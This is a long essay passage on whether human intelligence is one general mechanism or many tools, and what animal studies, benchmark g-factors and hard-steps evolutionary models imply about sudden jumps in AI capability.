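Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 percent on the first three skills, which concern the physical world. Children averaged 74 percent on the last three, and chimpanzees averaged 36. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved specialised skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use them to acquire most of their other abilities. They expect a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human mental skills.

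The tie on physical tasks depends partly on one of the four causality tasks, a single trial in which 74 percent of chimpanzees and 23 percent of children pulled in a reward with a stick. On the other three, children averaged 80 percent and chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a broader mechanism than a talent for social learning.

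Much of the difference on social tasks also comes from one skill, social learning, which had only three trials. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. In one communication task, pointing to the cup that held a reward, the apes did as well as the children.

Results from other animals make it unclear what the tasks measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes despite their smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for birds. Either a larger brain adds little to these abilities, or the tasks are too easy to show what it adds. If they are too easy, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two have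 similar general intelligence.

The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared apes that were far along in their development with humans who had barely started theirs. Adult humans would do much better than either group. Culture may explain most of that later improvement, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or children may have a more powerful general ability to learn that takes years to take full effect. Tests at a single age can't show which explanation is right.

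Even so, the results count against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which humans are better than apes at all kinds of thinking from the start. Dogs also provide some evidence for specialised social skills. They do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which suggests that breeding them to live with people improved their social skills without improving their other abilities.

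### A general factor in other animals

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single factor, *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in people's scores. If other animals have something similar, general intelligence is much older than our species.

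*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for general intelligence in animals, which is strongest in mice. A single factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in their test scores. Mice that score well on this factor are also better at reasoning tasks, such as working out by elimination what a new object means. Exercises that improve a mouse's working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) also raise its general score, which would be surprising if each test measured a separate skill.

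The evidence from primates is more mixed. Herrmann's team reanalysed its chimpanzee and child data in 2010 and found several factors but no *g* in either group. Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 similar tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found *g*, with genes accounting for about half the differences between individuals. In a comparison of 62 primate species, those that used more tools also tended to innovate more and learn more from each other. A single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation among species, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. But Amici and colleagues compared individual animals from seven primate species in *A Modular Mind?* and found no general factor.

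Burkart and colleagues suspect that the studies that found no *g* were too small or compared species that were too similar. They conclude that mice and primates probably have some general intelligence alongside specialised skills. More recently, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reported signs of general intelligence in pigeons.

Several critics deny that *g* is evidence of a general mechanism. Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and argue that it can't show how minds work or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled their objection *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how *g* could appear without any general ability. Suppose a mind consists of 100 independent tools, and each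 test uses 40 of them at random. Two tests will share 16 tools on average, so their scores will have a correlation of 0.4. In a set of ten such tests, one factor will account for about 46 percent of the variation, which is close to the figure found in humans.

Burkart and colleagues reply that *g* predicts things this model doesn't obviously explain. If each species had evolved its own tools for its own problems, we wouldn't expect the same species to do best in every area, or their lead to depend on brain size. This is a reasonable answer, though a larger brain might have room for more tools.

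*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes differences within a group. It doesn't measure how general any individual is. If everyone had identical abilities, *g* would disappear, but people could still learn both cookery and chemistry. So even a strong *g* in humans would be weak evidence of what separates humans from chimpanzees, which is another problem with using *g* in the argument about AI.

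If Burkart and colleagues are right about mice, the human line started with some general intelligence and then gained more, or gained something that made better use of it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that chimpanzees have most of what humans have, but it is harder to reconcile with any view in which generality appeared suddenly in our ancestors.

### Modules, cortex and skills that people learn

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are the best-known defenders of the opposite view, that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules. They argue mainly that broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones. A creature with ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million possible plans, and it may have seconds to decide. Evolution would therefore favour mechanisms that already contain the right assumptions about food, predators or rivals.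 Some birds that store food, for example, have an outstanding memory for places but are not especially clever in other ways.

Cosmides and Tooby supported the many-tools view with a logic puzzle about four cards. Most people pick the wrong cards when they have to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Many more succeed when they have to find out who is breaking a social rule, such as an age limit for drinking. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a module for detecting cheats. Critics answer that people may have learned to handle such rules from a lifetime of experience.

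Burkart and colleagues generalise this kind of reply. They distinguish primary modules, which are skills that evolution built in, from secondary modules, which are skills an animal learns until they become automatic. Both are fast and effortless, so those traits can't show that a skill is inborn. Chess players, for example, learn to recognise good moves at a glance. Evolution can also help a general learner by steering its attention. If a young animal is drawn to whatever its mother handles, it doesn't have to consider most of the million plans, and it doesn't need a separate module for each problem. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules*, a 2017 commentary, also supports the view that minds contain both.

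Cosmides and Tooby also accept that humans are flexible, so the disagreement here is about what produces that flexibility. They contrast the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals with the "improvisational intelligence" that lets people cope with new environments, but they think improvising well takes many specialised parts.

The structure of the brain offers some support for a general method of learning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex does the same basic computation on different inputs. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the area that normally processes sound. Cells there began to respond to the orientation of lines, and the ferrets could use those cells to see. But the cortex isn't completely uniform, since its areas differ in their connections and number of cells.

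Ferrets, mice and chimpanzees also have a uniform cortex, so it can't by itself explain why only humans build reactors. Ravens, which lack a mammal's layered cortex, also do well on the tests for apes. A uniform cortex makes it more plausible that a single learning method can acquire many skills, but it doesn't show whether humans pulled ahead because they have more cortex, because their cortex is connected differently, or because they have much more to learn from.

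The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues for the last of these in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She compares imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds to reading. Reading changes the brain and soon becomes automatic, but it is far too recent for humans to have evolved a reading module. Heyes thinks children learn the other skills from people around them in much the same way. On her account, genes supply a modest starter kit that includes greater tolerance of others, more attention to faces and voices, and a stronger general ability to learn and to control one's own thoughts.

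This is a minority view, especially about language, but it shows a weakness in the evidence from toddlers. A two-and-a-half-year-old has spent its whole life among people who point, demonstrate and talk to it. Its lead in social learning could come from a specialised skill that evolved, as Herrmann and colleagues suppose, or from practice with a general one.

If Heyes is right, a newborn has a general way of learning and an adult has a large collection of learned tools, so whether the mind is one mechanism or many tools depends on its stage of development. Similarly, a language model starts as one network with one training method and ends up with thousands of skills. The argument about AI therefore depends less on the finished mind than on how easily the learning process behind it can improve.

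### The common factor in AI test scores

Research on language models has found something very like Spearman's *g*. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a model's size explained about a quarter of its score on that factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and ten benchmarks, found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues had instead found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. They had data on only 29 models.

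These figures are higher than those for people, partly because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Two tests will therefore rank a mixture of old and new models in much the same order even if they measure unrelated skills. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and for 77 percent after he removed the effect of release date. So models that are unusually good for their age at one thing tend to be unusually good at others.

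Krakauer also suggests that AI is becoming less uniform. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent over the following six months, and 64 percent after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As he acknowledges, the last figure comes from only four models. With four models, the main factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually considerably more. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that newer models are more specialised, though it is a reason to investigate whether they are.

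Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. We would expect a much larger difference if mathematics and programming were unrelated skills. But Epoch AI warns that the spread of the models' release dates inflates these correlations.

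Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations, either of which could account for the correlation between AI models' scores on different benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. A company that spent twice as much each year on ten unrelated skills would see all ten scores rise together.

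The essay finds some evidence for the contingent world in the variation left after the main factor, which accounts for about half of the variation in its data. The next largest factor separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite strengths. The models at the computer-task end turned out to be versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this didn't make its models equally exceptional at mathematics. The second factor is only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries to be stronger evidence, because that spending would be wasteful if models improved at everything without it.

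Skills that are closely related in people can be quite separate in AI, according to *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025), which compared more than 80 models. For years, people with no special training could solve abstract visual puzzles that the best models could not, while the same models outscored them on graduate-level science questions, so no single scale of intelligence could rank people and models correctly.

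AI's history contains examples of each of Epoch AI's worlds. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but couldn't do anything else. A few years later, models trained just to predict text overtook specialised programs for translation, summarising and many other language tasks. This is the best evidence so far that one method can acquire many skills at once, without engineers having to design each one separately. It doesn't show that the skills come from one underlying ability, since the text the models learned from already contained examples of nearly all of them.

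A better test would be to give models a kind of problem that was absent from their training data and see whether the generally stronger models do better. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what the training data contained. If the contingent explanation is right, AI can keep improving at all skills for as long as companies can pay for it, but there is little reason to expect progress on one skill to improve the others much.

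### Why generality does not imply a jump

Whether an ability is broad and whether it arrives suddenly are separate questions. Even if intelligence is one mechanism, it could improve slowly. If it got 2 percent better each year, every skill that depends on it would too, and all of them would double in 35 years without a jump in any year. Conversely, a collection of tools can become far more useful overnight if it gains an essential part it was missing.

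| | Gradual progress | Sudden progress |
|---|---|---|
| One general mechanism | Computer processors, which for decades made nearly every program a little faster each year | AlphaZero, whose one learning method surpassed the leading programs at chess, shogi and Go in 2017 |
| Many separate tools | Medicine, which has added vaccines, anaesthetics, antibiotics and scans over two centuries | Driverless taxis, which can't replace a driver until the last necessary skill is good enough |

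Yudkowsky's argument depends on the case in the top right-hand box. AI Impacts examines a version of it called "one algorithm". If intelligence is simple, people might discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a great deal of progress. But people have invented many simple and valuable things, and large discontinuities are still rare. To accept the argument, AI Impacts would need reason to think intelligence is exceptionally simple, and evidence that exceptionally simple inventions tend to cause jumps. It also isn't sure that AlphaZero was a true discontinuity, because few people may have been trying to build one program for several games before then.

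The argument also depends on whether the algorithm is already known. If modern neural networks are basically the right mechanism, what remains is to add computing power and data, which usually brings gradual progress. Discovering the mechanism could cause a jump only if it is still missing, as Byrnes thinks it is.

The driverless taxi comes from another argument on AI Impacts' list. A machine that replaces a person needs every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill is adequate, the others may be far better than human. For example, a car that is finally safe enough to drive alone might already be much better than people at noticing cyclists. Cyclists' safety would then improve sharply when the car replaces a driver, though none of its skills has jumped. AI Impacts replies that this would happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and jumps are uncommon even though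 such replacements are common. People can also usually do whatever the machine can't, which makes the change more gradual.

This fourth combination also affects how we should read Herrmann and colleagues' evidence from children and apes. Their results suggest that humans gained a specialised social skill rather than a more powerful general mind. Such a skill could still have produced a jump, although the results are often taken as evidence against one. Apes already had memory, some understanding of tools and a rough sense of number. If they lacked only a reliable way to learn from each other, adding it could have made all their other skills more useful.

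Developers would get more warning of a jump that comes from adding one missing tool than of a jump that comes from discovering a general mechanism. If a system can do every part of a job except remember last week's work, its developers can see what is missing, test for it and estimate the effect of adding it. But tests of existing skills can't show how close anyone is to discovering a general mechanism.

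## What observation selection effects hide

People have tried to learn from evolution how hard such a mechanism is to discover. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind natural selection produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it before long. Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before people built aircraft. But people could have lived on a planet where nothing flew, whereas any planet they lived on would have at least one intelligent species, their own.

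In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, everyone who investigates will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to collect evidence.

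### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories in which more observers exist.

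Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. After heads, everyone is in one of those rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so by self-sampling alone heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also makes tails 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

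On the self-sampling view, the mere fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every evolved intelligent being would observe something similar. Other facts about evolution still count as evidence. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely, one in which echolocation evolves on 1 percent of comparable planets and one in which it evolves on all of them. Learning that it evolved on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first, because a species could ask the question even on a planet without echolocation.

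The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution. If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as in the hard case. Even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts the assumption would still be almost certain that it was false. Some facts limit how easy evolution can have been. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which would be unusual if it normally evolved fast, and we see no aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the assumption still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

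That is a lot to infer from almost no observation. The same assumption implies that if there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. People who find this unacceptable have to look for evidence from evolution that the selection effect does not bias.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

One such fact is convergent evolution, in which lineages develop similar traits independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Yet octopuses use tools, communicate visually and have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, deceive rivals who might steal their food. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket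 of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the non-human great apes in tool use and sense of number.

None of these animals is our ancestor, so humans could have evolved even if all of them had stayed simple. If it took extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to a brain as good as a crow's, we would expect to find such brains only in our own lineage. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think this part of evolution was not extremely hard. They think this matters for AI because the steps most relevant to designing a mind probably came after the first nervous systems.

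The inference has several weak points. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution could never extend to human level, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a scientist. All these animals also share an ancestor, which may have had a lucky feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Finally, no animal outside the human line has reached human level, so convergence can't show how hard it was to get from their level to ours.

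Only one species on Earth has evolved human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that evolving it was very hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are now the dominant tool-users, so a second intelligent species would have little chance to develop. If another species had evolved this intelligence first, its members would be the ones asking why they were alone. Observers should therefore mostly expect to be alone on their planet, even if intelligence evolves easily.

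Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily once simple nervous systems exist. The shared ancestor may have had an unusually extendable kind of brain, which we see only because of the selection effect. Or there may have been an extremely lucky step between the minds of crows or chimpanzees and our own. Researchers have tried to choose between these explanations using the dates of evolutionary events.

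### Why hard steps all look alike

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter developed the idea in 1983 to explain why intelligence appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. It took about 4.5 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it would be odd if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we would expect to live on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

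Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, and that once step *i* becomes possible, it has a small constant chance *λᵢ* of happening in any year. The probability density for a wait of *tᵢ* years is then *λᵢ*e^(−*λᵢtᵢ*). If the planet is habitable for only *T* years, and *T* is much shorter than each expected wait 1/*λᵢ*, the exponential is practically 1 and the density is about *λᵢ* for any wait within that window. The density for all the steps together is the product *λ*₁*λ*₂…*λₙ*, which is the same for every set of waits that fits into the window. All those sets are therefore equally likely among the planets that succeed, so the difficulty of the steps affects how many planets succeed but not when the steps tend to happen on those planets.

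The steps therefore fall like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. They divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, including the time left over at the end, and each gap has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The first gap is longer than *x* only if all *n* points land beyond *x*, which has probability (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ. All the gaps have the same distribution, so the probability that any given gap is shorter than *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ.

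Hanson noticed this pattern in 1998 and explained it with an example. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who open all five.

| Usual time to pick the lock | Average time among those who succeed |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| (Time left at the end) | 14 minutes |

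We could identify the two easy locks from the successful attempts, but we couldn't tell a 10-hour lock from a 100-hour one, or from one that usually takes a million years. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to steps whose chance of success grows over time, and to branching paths in which several steps compete.

The habitable time Earth has left limits how many hard steps evolution can have taken. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and 1.1 billion remain, then with seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the planets that complete them all in time would have at least that much time left. With a hundred hard steps, only about one in five billion would. Luck may therefore have helped our ancestors a few times, but it can't have sped up hundreds of separate improvements.

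### Whether the human step was too quick to be hard

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses this model to argue that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step. He concludes that getting from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was "apparently smooth sailing" for natural selection, or at least no harder than it looks. He also thinks a hard step is improbable, though not quite impossible, in the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors had mouse-like minds.

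With five hard steps in a window of five billion years, the average gap is about 830 million years. The probability that a given gap is shorter than seven million years is 1 − (1 − 0.0014)⁵, or about 0.7 percent.

But the calculation applies to the gap between two hard steps. It implies that our ancestors are very unlikely to have passed two since the split from chimpanzees, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that there was at most one. A single hard step could have come long after the previous one, which might have been the first nervous system, more than half a billion years earlier, with ordinary evolution in between.

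Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion depends on when the step became possible. If it had to start from a kind of mind that first existed at the split, it had about a billion years to happen, and the chance of it happening in the first seven million was again about 0.7 percent. But monkeys and ravens score about as well as apes on the tests researchers have given all three. Minds good enough for the step may therefore have existed for tens of millions of years before the split, which would make the wait much longer than seven million years. The table shows how much the starting date matters, again for five hard steps in five billion years. The first date is a generous figure for the split, which DNA puts at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The others come from Shulman's slides and from Shulman and Bostrom.

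| When the wait began | Years ago | Chance of a gap this short or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 7 million | 0.7% |
| First great apes | 16 million | 1.6% |
| First primates | 70 million | 7% |
| Last ancestor shared with crows | 300 million | 27% |
| Last ancestor shared with octopuses | 560 million | 45% |

If a brain like a crow's was enough, the right figure lies somewhere above the fourth row, because the ancestor we share with crows was presumably less clever than a crow. A 7 percent chance is evidence against a hard step but far from rules one out. But the step may also have required something besides a good brain, such as free hands or life in large groups. In that case the wait began later, and the short interval is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

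*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay from an online forum, describes how a very lucky step could fit into such a short interval. It divides human intelligence into a hard part, which natural selection could find only by extreme luck, and an easy part, which selection could improve in the usual way. In this account, a chimpanzee-like ancestor happened to acquire the hard part, and selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to use it. The story would be less plausible if some other trait that the step needed had evolved only shortly before. The essay's best candidate for such a trait is hands, which it dates to 100 million years ago, early enough to leave a long wait. The dates fit this story, but they also fit a simpler one that requires no great luck. One reader objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem to be self-aware, so a hard step should have come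 earlier.

Disasters could also make a hard step look quick. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include events that undo earlier steps. A step vulnerable to such events has to happen before the next disaster, not just before the planet becomes uninhabitable. On the planets that succeed, it will therefore have happened quickly, however improbable it was. If something wiped out all ape-like animals about once every ten million years, about half of the successful waits would be shorter than seven million years. Evolutionary dead ends have the same effect, because a lineage has to take the lucky step before it settles into a way of life that rules that step out.

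The risk of such a disaster is enough to favour planets where the step came fast, even if none ever struck Earth. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that complex life is easier to destroy than simple life, so hard steps should come at shorter and shorter intervals towards the present. They think past estimates may therefore have missed some recent hard steps, possibly including larger brains and language. We don't know how often a disaster would wipe out every lineage capable of the human step, so their model shows only that the dates are consistent with a recent hard step.

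### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether we need hard steps to explain the dates. The most commonly proposed candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*, which are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average. Mills and colleagues suggest that each transition came soon after conditions on Earth's surface allowed it.

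The main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 percent. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until 400 to 420 million years ago, after about nine tenths of Earth's history so far. On this account, humans came late because the planet became suitable late, not because they were improbable.

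Mills and colleagues also doubt that a transition must be improbable if it seems to have happened only once. The first species to make it may leave no room for others, and any others that do make it may die out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestors of plants gained their machinery for photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed. Mills and colleagues also note that other animals have nearly every ability that seems necessary for human technology. Human-level intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates before our species displaced its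 rivals.

Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) that rising oxygen might well explain the date of any one transition. But the gaps between transitions also seem to be about as long as the time Earth has left. He thinks hard steps would explain this, and that it would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He adds that if evolution is easy, it is difficult to understand why we see no other civilisations. There would have to be an extremely improbable "try-once" step, in which a planet or civilisation permanently enters either the right state or the wrong one.

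The even spacing supports Hanson less than it seems to, because researchers already knew the dates when they picked the candidates. The proposed number of hard steps also varies, from Carter's one or two to the ten proposed by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. Mills and colleagues say they haven't disproved the model. Astronomers may eventually be able to test it, because if Mills and colleagues are right, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres.

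Oxygen explains little about the human jump in particular. The air had been suitable for close to 400 million years before the split from chimpanzees, and crows, elephants and other apes breathed it without developing advanced technology. If something in the environment held intelligence back until the last few million years, it must have been something other than oxygen. If human intelligence was the only hard step, Carter's reasoning still applies to whatever part of Earth's window was left once conditions allowed that step.

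### Rarity and steepness

Observation selection effects mainly hide how improbable it was that human intelligence would evolve. The argument for a sudden jump in AI capability depends mostly on a separate question, which is how steeply intelligence rose once it began to increase. A very improbable development can still happen quickly once it starts.

The hard-step model can show how much observation selection effects distort the apparent steepness of the climb from an ape-like mind to a human one. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a window *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If the climb takes a further *d* years, the hard steps have to fit into the remaining time, and the chance becomes proportional to (*T* − *d*)ⁿ. The next table compares planets that differ only in how long this climb takes, assuming five hard steps and a window of five billion years.

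| Length of the climb | Chance of producing observers in time, relative to a 7-million-year climb |
|---|---|
| 7 million years | 1 |
| 70 million years | 0.94 |
| 500 million years | 0.59 |
| 1 billion years | 0.33 |
| 2 billion years | 0.08 |

Planets where the last stretch of the evolution of intelligence took 70 million years would produce observers almost as often as planets where it took seven million. If a slow last stretch were typical, most observers would find one in their fossil record. Humans were bound to find that intelligence had evolved, but they could have found that the last stretch was slow. Its shortness is therefore evidence that short stretches are typical, though from only one case.

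Disasters would introduce more bias. If one wiped out every lineage still evolving toward human-level intelligence about once in 50 million years, a seven-million-year climb would have an 87 percent chance of finishing and a 70-million-year climb only 25 percent. The ratio of fast to slow climbs that observers see would then be 3.5 times the true ratio. Competition has a similar effect, because the first lineage to reach human level is more likely to be a fast climber. But that bias wouldn't mislead people much about AI, since the first very capable AI is also likely to come from whichever design improves fastest.

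Neanderthals let us check the steepness without relying on our own success. Their line separated from ours long after the split from chimpanzees, and we could have evolved without them. Yet their brains became at least as large as ours, and Püschel and colleagues found that hominin brain growth was fastest in them. If each increase had required great luck, a second line would be very unlikely to have had so much of it. Any extraordinary luck probably came before the two lines separated, and natural selection could produce the later growth without it. But this evidence is about brain size, and we don't know how closely Neanderthals matched *Homo sapiens* in ability.

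Selection effects do weaken one part of the original argument. Its defenders say that only a small change in design separates humans from chimpanzees, but this doesn't show that such a change is easy to find. If it required five mutations that were each useless or harmful alone, it would barely alter the genome, yet natural selection would almost never assemble it. We might then exist only because it happened on our planet, out of a vast number where it didn't.

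### What an accident would mean for AI

If the human jump was a rare accident, its implications for AI depend on whether engineers have to repeat the accident or can copy the result. Repeating it by simulating evolution looks hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. They expected a well-designed search to reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, though they couldn't say how many. But if evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no plausible reduction would be enough.

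Unlike evolution, engineers can plan and use theory. Shulman notes that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. Engineers also have working examples to study. Yudkowsky remarks that if AI research became stuck below the level of a mouse, researchers could examine real mice. At the human level, they have human brains to study and an enormous amount of writing for AI systems to learn from. One case of intelligence arising by accident is enough to copy, so AI could still go through a jump like the human one even if intelligence is extremely rare in the universe.

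Rarity would affect when a jump comes and how much warning people get. If all the hard steps came early in the history of life, the later steps were comparatively easy, and Shulman suggests that human-level AI might follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning. If there was a hard step between apes and humans, AI could instead stay at roughly an ape's level for a long time, then improve suddenly when someone found what was missing.

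The second case would weaken Christiano's argument. He thinks apes lacked simple improvements because evolution wasn't selecting for them, and he expects developers to find the equivalents while AI is still weak. But if apes lacked something that was almost impossible to find, developers might overlook it for years too, even though they want it. As Ngo argued about overlooked insights, the delay could make the eventual jump larger. However, learning from human writing might prevent a jump, because a system could pick up the results of the accident one skill at a time, without its developers having to discover what made people intelligent.

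Yudkowsky would suspect a hidden hard step if many different AI systems went through long chains of self-improvement and all stalled at about the same point, somewhere below the general intelligence of a mouse. He wouldn't otherwise expect such different systems to get stuck in the same place. He would then worry about the first system to get past that point, because the rest of the way to human intelligence might be easy. He didn't have much confidence in this advice, and in 2013 he saw no particular sign that AI had become stuck anywhere short of mouse-level intelligence.

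## How far a single case can shift a belief

Even if human intelligence was an accident, it proves that a small change to an ape's mind can have enormous effects. People who argue from human evolution usually also want to conclude that AI developers will probably come across a similar change. That depends on how common such changes are, and a single case is little evidence of that. One patient's recovery from a disease, for example, proves that recovery is possible but is little guide to other patients' chances.

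### Existence and frequency

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when it concerns which kinds of mind can exist. He says that developers might build other kinds of AI before they reach a mind like ours, but that this wouldn't make such a mind any less possible.

His argument is weaker on how common smooth paths to intelligence are, because we can't tell that from a single path. He thinks evolution skipped the nearly human stage because of how the human kind of mind works, but he allows that another kind might improve more smoothly.

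A single case should move an estimate of frequency less when the estimate is firmer. Suppose someone expects a jump on 10 percent of the possible routes to human-level intelligence. If that figure rests on something like one jump in ten comparable cases, counting the human case as another jump makes it two in eleven, or 18 percent. If it rests on ten jumps in a hundred cases, it rises only to 11 percent. But if the person believes that all routes are alike, so that either every one contains a jump or none does, a single jump shows that they all do. Yudkowsky's inference is strong to the extent that evolution's route and a developer's route are alike in this way.

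### The ceiling on the update

Christiano argues that the human case can't settle the matter, because humans might have jumped for a reason unrelated to the nature of intelligence. He says the prior probability of his own explanation limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the human jump.

The bound follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Intelligence is "jumpy" if minds in general gain power abruptly as they improve. Suppose a jump in human capability was certain if intelligence is jumpy and had a 30 percent chance if it isn't, because selection might shift towards abilities it had neglected. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who gave jumpy intelligence a 10 percent probability, which is odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 3.3 to 9 after considering the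 human case, which is a probability of 27 percent.

The ratio is at most 3.3 on these assumptions. If jumpy intelligence would have produced a jump like ours 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 18 percent.

| Chance of a human jump if intelligence isn't jumpy | Likelihood ratio | Belief that started at 10% | Belief that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
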